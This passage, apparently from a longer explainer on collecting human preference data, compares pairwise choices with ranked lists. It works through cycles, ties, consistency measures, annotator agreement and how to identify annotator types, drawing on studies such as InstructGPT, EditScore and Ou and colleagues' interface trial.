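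## What changes when the annotator sees the whole ordering?

A listwise interface shows the annotator three or more items at once and asks for a ranking. A ranking can't contain a cycle, so if her preferences form one, she has to give up one of them before she can submit her answer. A model trained on that answer can't learn from the cycle because it was never recorded.

Labelling projects use several designs, which differ in how much of the ordering the annotator sees:

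| Design | What the annotator does | Where cycles can appear |
|---|---|---|
| Separate pairs | Picks the better of two items, one pair at a time | Anywhere |
| Pairs with flags | Does the same, but gets a message when her answers form a cycle | Anywhere, until she changes an answer |
| Best and worst | Picks the best and the worst of about four items | Only between screens |
| Full ranking | Puts all the items on the screen in order, often by dragging them | Only between screens |
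| Ranking with ties | Does the same, but may put several items in one tier | Only between screens |
| Ranking with distances | Also shows how far apart the items are | Only between screens |

AI developers adopted short lists early. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how annotators ranked four to nine answers to each prompt for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, and the researchers kept all the pairs from one prompt in a single training batch because they overlap so much. An annotator who ranks nine answers as efficiently as possible needs only about 19 comparisons. She may never have made the other 17, which follow from the order, as they do when a sorting program skips questions.

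In *EditScore* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), experts sorted five edited versions of an image into tiers. If version 3 is in the top tier, versions 1 and 2 in the second, and versions 4 and 5 in the third, the ranking yields eight pairs rather than ten, because the researchers drop the two ties. The experts ranked the versions separately on how well they followed the instruction, how well they preserved the rest of the image, and overall quality. These rankings produced 3,072 pairs for testing reward models.

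Some ranked lists are built from scores, without people ranking the items. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tests AI judges on 331 sets of two, three or four research reports. Other AI judges scored the reports using marking schemes, and those scores determined the correct orders. People who had or were studying for doctorates then removed the sets on which they completely disagreed with the AI. Because the orders come from scores, they would contain no cycles whatever people thought of the reports.

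### Why a list is always consistent

The annotator who compared items A to E in pairs and wrongly put the worst, E, over the best, A, had a coefficient of consistency of 0.4. Suppose another annotator ranks the same items by dragging and accidentally drops E at the top. Her list, E, A, B, C, D, gets four pairs wrong instead of one, but her coefficient is 1, as it would be if she had shuffled the items without reading them.

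Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026) write in *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* that list-based methods could largely prevent violations of transitivity. That is true, but only because an ordered list cannot record a cycle, so a perfect transitivity score is no evidence that anyone judged better.

Flagging contradictions can create the same false consistency. If an annotator gets each question wrong 20% of the time, four out of five circular triads contain one wrong answer and the fifth contains two, so the average is 1.2 wrong answers. If the program shows her the cycle and she reverses one of the three answers at random to get rid of the message, the cycle disappears, but the average rises to 1.4 because she is more likely to reverse a right answer than a wrong one. If she judges all three pairs again, as carefully as before, the average falls to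 0.6.

A flag therefore helps only if the annotator looks at the items again. The program should let her keep her answers if she stands by them, since the cycle may reflect her real preferences. It should also store her original answers, which are the only record of how consistent she was. She still gets no warning about mistakes that form no cycle, such as swapping two adjacent items in the ordering.

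### Tests that a list can fail

A fair comparison of pairs and lists needs a measure on which both can do poorly, such as test-retest agreement. The annotator ranks the same items again a week later, starting from a newly shuffled order. The list must be reshuffled because an annotator can submit a draggable list without moving anything. If she did that both times and the starting order were the same, her agreement would be perfect.

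Shuffling also lets the project measure how much the starting order influences people. If it has no influence, Kendall's tau between the starting order and the final order should average zero. With 100 independent lists of five items, the margin of error is about 0.08.

A project can also check how well the results from each interface predict answers on separately collected pairs. It should first turn the annotator's pairwise answers into a ranking, because comparing a finished list with raw answers would favour the list even if she judged equally well in both interfaces. Suppose she makes a mistake on 10% of pairs. Her true ranking would predict 90% of her later answers, but a single earlier answer would match the later one only 82% of the time, because either could be the mistake.

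Agreement between annotators is easier to collect than an annotator's agreement with herself, but harder to interpret, because annotators may have different preferences. Suppose half of the annotators choose A over B 90% of the time, and the other half choose B 90% of the time. Two annotators picked at random then disagree 50% of the time, while one annotator asked twice contradicts herself 18% of the time. An interface that prevented every slip would reduce the 18% to zero but leave the 50% unchanged, so a team that measured only agreement between annotators would miss the improvement.

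Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that the gap between these two rates measures the lasting differences between people. In the example the gap is 32 percentage points, and it would be zero if everyone had the same chance of choosing A. The proof assumes that a person's repeated answers are independent, so it fails if people remember their first answers. Saravanan and colleagues also show that repeating a question cannot distinguish an annotator who sees no difference from one who keeps changing her mind, because both contradict themselves equally often. The project needs a "no preference" option to tell them apart.

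A labelling procedure can guarantee agreement, just as it can guarantee consistency. In the *EditScore* project, two experts discussed each ranking until they agreed, so their final agreement is not evidence of the ranking's quality. A separate check provides better evidence: the rankings from a single pair of experts matched the majority vote of the whole expert pool more than 97% of the time.

*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs with ratings in the kind of trial that lists also need. Fifteen experts, five for each of three kinds of Chinese painting, judged the same paintings on the same five qualities in both formats. The researchers turned each expert's pairwise answers into a ranking before measuring agreement. Kendall's W, which is 1 if all experts give the same ranking, averaged 0.795 for pairs and 0.697 for ratings. When the researchers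 split the experts into two groups, the groups' rankings also matched more closely with pairs (a correlation of 0.836, against 0.757 for ratings). Agreement was still higher with pairs when both formats had the same number of judgements.

Another approach is to ask annotators which ranking best describes their preferences. In *Pairwise, Magnitude, or Stars* (2016), people saw the rankings produced from their own pairwise answers and from two kinds of rating. They chose the pairwise ranking most often, although judging every pair took the longest. People also tended to favour whichever method they had used last, so a trial of this kind should vary the order of the methods.

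### A trial with 360 people

Ou and colleagues compared pairs and lists directly in a paper they wrote in 2022 and posted in October 2026. Their participants steered a program that summarised news articles or adjusted the colours of photos, rather than labelling a fixed set of items. In each round, participants judged new versions, and the program used their judgements to choose the next ones. After four exploratory rounds, participants could stop as soon as they were satisfied, up to a limit of 20 rounds. Each person worked on three articles or three photos.

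The researchers collected data from 635 people and kept 360 who met their standards, which included a minimum time per round. This left 30 people for each combination of task and interface. The six interfaces were:

- a slider for rating one version
- a choice between two versions, with ties allowed
- a separate slider for each of several versions
- a strict ranking of several versions
- a ranking with ties
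- a ranking with ties and distances, on a scale from "Terrible" to "Excellent"

All six also let people answer "I don't know". The reported times imply that the lists held four versions.

People spent longer on each screen when it showed a list instead of a pair. According to the fitted models, they took about 67 seconds for a list of summaries with distances and 40 seconds for a pair. For photos, they took about 22 seconds for a list and 7 for a pair. The time per summary was about the same in both interfaces, but each photo took 5.5 seconds in a list and 3.4 in a pair. Ou and colleagues nevertheless conclude that lists did not increase the time per item.

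Lists are still faster per answer, because each one settles more pairs. A strict ranking of four versions settles six pairs, but it is worth at most 4.6 independent yes/no answers, because four items have only 24 possible rankings. Even by this stricter count, annotators took about 15 seconds per answer with lists and 40 with pairs when judging summaries, and about 5 seconds with lists and 7 with pairs when judging photos.

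People needed the most rounds with the single slider. With summaries, pairs and lists both took about seven rounds per article. With photos, pairs took more rounds than the ranking that allowed ties in one test, but pairs and the list that showed distances did not differ significantly.

Participants declared many more ties in the list with distances than with pairs, about 7 per article against 1.8, and about 9 per photo against 0.6. However, a screen of four versions contains six pairs, so people had six times as many chances to declare a tie in each round. They declared about four times as many ties with summaries and fifteen times as many with photos, so relative to the number of chances, the list made ties less common with summaries and more common with photos.

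With summaries, people answered "I don't know" about six times as often in the strict ranking, which didn't allow ties, as in the ranking that did. With photos, the difference was smaller and not statistically significant. Some of the "I don't know" answers in the strict ranking were probably ties that people had no other way to record.

The published figures for satisfaction conflict. In the text, Ou and colleagues report that people who judged summaries were more satisfied with the ranking with ties (73.7 out of 100) than with pairs (63.8). Their statistical models give the opposite result:

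| Interface | Satisfaction with summaries | Satisfaction with photos |
|---|---|---|
| Pair | 69 | 58 |
| Several sliders | 56 | 61 |
| Strict ranking | 58 | 62 |
| Ranking with ties | 59 | 64 |
| Ranking with ties and distances | 65 | 60 |

In these figures, pairs rank first for summaries and last for photos, and many of the differences could be due to chance. The figures don't support the paper's statement that people were significantly more satisfied with lists than with pairs. People did feel they had given clearer feedback on photos with the list that showed distances than with pairs (83 against 69), but not on summaries.

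Ou and colleagues recommend the list with distances mainly because the program estimated that people liked its results better. Their table supports this for photos, but for summaries the estimate is much higher for pairs. The estimate is also a poor basis for comparison, because the program calculates it from different kinds of answers in each interface.

The study's listed measures do not include cycles, test-retest agreement or agreement between participants. The study is therefore useful evidence about speed and the use of ties, but it does not show whether people judge more consistently when they see a list.

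### Buttons or dragging

*Baby Bear* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of judging four product reviews at once. The star rating each reviewer had given the product provided an outside standard for checking the results. In one interface, annotators ticked the most positive and the most negative review in two columns of buttons, which settles the order of five of the six pairs, all but the middle two. In the other, annotators dragged all four reviews along a vertical bar, which also recorded the distances between them.

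The researchers combined the screens with a method based on quicksort that uses two pivots instead of one. The most positive and most negative reviews on the first screen became the pivots. Each later screen showed both pivots with two new reviews, which ended up above, between or below them. Three rounds of this, each splitting every existing group into three, sorted the reviews into 27 groups, from the most negative to the most positive.

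Both interfaces ordered the reviews broadly in line with their star ratings, but dragging gave more scattered results than the buttons, with more reviews far from where they belonged. Dragging requires more precision and gives people more chances to slip. The sorting method may have made the slips do more damage, because a review placed in the wrong group is never again compared with the reviews in the right one. Only one person judged each screen, so nobody else's answer could correct the mistake.

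For large projects, Han and colleagues recommend rating one review at a time with a slider, which was much cheaper and gave scores that correlated 0.88 with the star ratings. However, the tone of a review is fairly easy to rate without comparing it with others, and two good chatbot answers may be harder to rate separately.

### What the full view hides

An annotator who sees all the items can apply one criterion throughout. When she compares separate pairs, she may shift from judging accuracy to judging clarity without noticing. Seeing all the answers together makes her more likely to realise that she has to choose between the two criteria. She can also move an item that looks out of place, whereas the listeners who compared computer-generated sounds could not go back to earlier pairs.

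Early mistakes can also go uncorrected when the annotator sees the whole ordering. After ordering four answers, she may look for a place for the fifth without checking the first four. Long lists are also tiring. Nine answers of 300 words each add up to 2,700 words, and she has to remember the first while she reads the last. She may then rank the best and worst with care and leave the middle mostly as she found it. Neither Ou and colleagues nor Han and colleagues measured anchoring or fatigue, so it is unclear how much of the speed advantage remains after accounting for these effects.

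Seeing a list may change what people prefer. In Butler and Pogrebna's experiment, people ranked a safe £10 first among three lotteries more often than they chose it over one of the other two in a direct choice. Anyone who wants to know which of two chatbot answers people would choose should therefore be careful about inferring it from a ranking of a longer list.

Ties are a problem even in lists that allow them. Suppose the annotator sees no difference between A and B, or between B and C, but finds A slightly better than C. Crowd workers who judged separate pairs often produced this pattern. With tiers, she has three options, and each of them misrepresents her view:

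- She can put all three in one tier, which loses her preference for A over C.
- She can put A above B and C, which adds a preference for A over B.
- She can put C below A and B, which adds a preference for B over C.

She can record her view in a list with distances by placing B halfway between A and C, if the project team treats any gap below a certain threshold as a tie. The team still has to choose the threshold, and people may leave different-sized gaps between items they can barely tell apart.

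A single ranking cannot record a conflict between criteria that leads to a cycle. In the earlier example with scores for accuracy, clarity and tone, it would hide the fact that each answer loses to another on two of the three criteria. A separate ranking for each criterion, like those that Luo and colleagues collected, would preserve the conflict, and an additional overall ranking would show how the annotator resolved it. The extra rankings take time, but the annotator has to read the answers only once.

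### Telling types of annotator apart

Lists also link several judgements to the same person, an advantage unrelated to cycles. Raheja and Pochhi's point that pairwise choices cannot identify the types of annotator in a mixed pool comes from *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025). That paper's proof uses two groups of equal size with exactly opposite preferences.

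Suppose half of the annotators rank three answers A, B, C, and the other half rank them C, B, A. If each person judges only one pair, the votes on every pair split evenly, as they would if everyone had guessed, and collecting more votes wouldn't reveal the difference. If each person instead picks a favourite from all three answers, A and C each get half the votes and B gets none, whereas guessing would give each answer a third.

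Jeremy Fox and colleagues published the general theorem for three or more options in 2012, and Chidambaram and colleagues apply it to AI training. The theorem assumes that each person scores answers by a weighted sum of their features and chooses according to a model like Bradley-Terry. It also requires that the answers vary enough in their features and that a person's type does not affect which answers they see. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for another common model of choice. In that model, choices of the best of three answers can reveal whether people who like one answer also tend to like another, which pairwise choices cannot.

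Chidambaram and colleagues tested the idea on simulated people with three personalities, two of them exact opposites. Each simulated person made one choice. When the method learned from choices among three phrases, it predicted the preferences of each of the two opposite personalities correctly 58% of the time, compared with 52% and 55% when it learned from pairs. For the third personality, learning from pairs was slightly more accurate, at 65% against 63%. The improvement from using three phrases is modest, and real annotators seldom have exactly opposite tastes.

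The limitation of pairs applies when each person is anonymous and judges only one pair. Chidambaram and colleagues also show that many varied pairs from one person can reveal her preferences, and *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that two pairs from each person are enough to estimate how much people differ. In the example with opposite groups, everyone who prefers A to B also prefers B to C, so linking two answers from each person would reveal the groups. A project can therefore get much of the benefit of lists by recording which annotator gave each answer, and it loses that benefit if it splits its lists into anonymous pairs.

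### Cycles between screens

A list prevents cycles only among the items on one screen. A project with more items than fit on a screen has to combine several lists, and the combined preferences can form a cycle. An annotator may rank A over B on one screen, B over C on a second and C over A on a third because of a slip, a change of criterion or the influence of the other items on each screen. Combining lists from different people can also produce Condorcet's circular majorities. Most of the translation rankings that Lopez studied contained cycles for reasons like these.

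Combined lists still tend to look more consistent than separate pairs. For example, a project can arrange 13 items on 13 screens of four so that every pair appears on exactly one screen. Of the 286 triples, 52 lie within a screen and cannot be circular. The pairs in each of the other 234 triples come from three different screens, so an annotator who orders every screen at random makes a quarter of those triples circular on average, or 58.5. An annotator who guesses at all 78 pairs separately averages 71.5 circular triples. Although both answer without reading the items, their expected coefficients of consistency are 0.36 and 0.21, respectively.

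The project can remove this advantage by counting only the triples whose pairs come from three different screens. Both guessers would then make 25% of those triples circular. If careful annotators produced a lower share of circular triples with lists than with separate pairs, this would be evidence that seeing several items at once makes people more consistent. At the speeds Ou and colleagues measured for summaries, each annotator would need about 14 minutes for the 13 lists and about 52 minutes for the 78 pairs.
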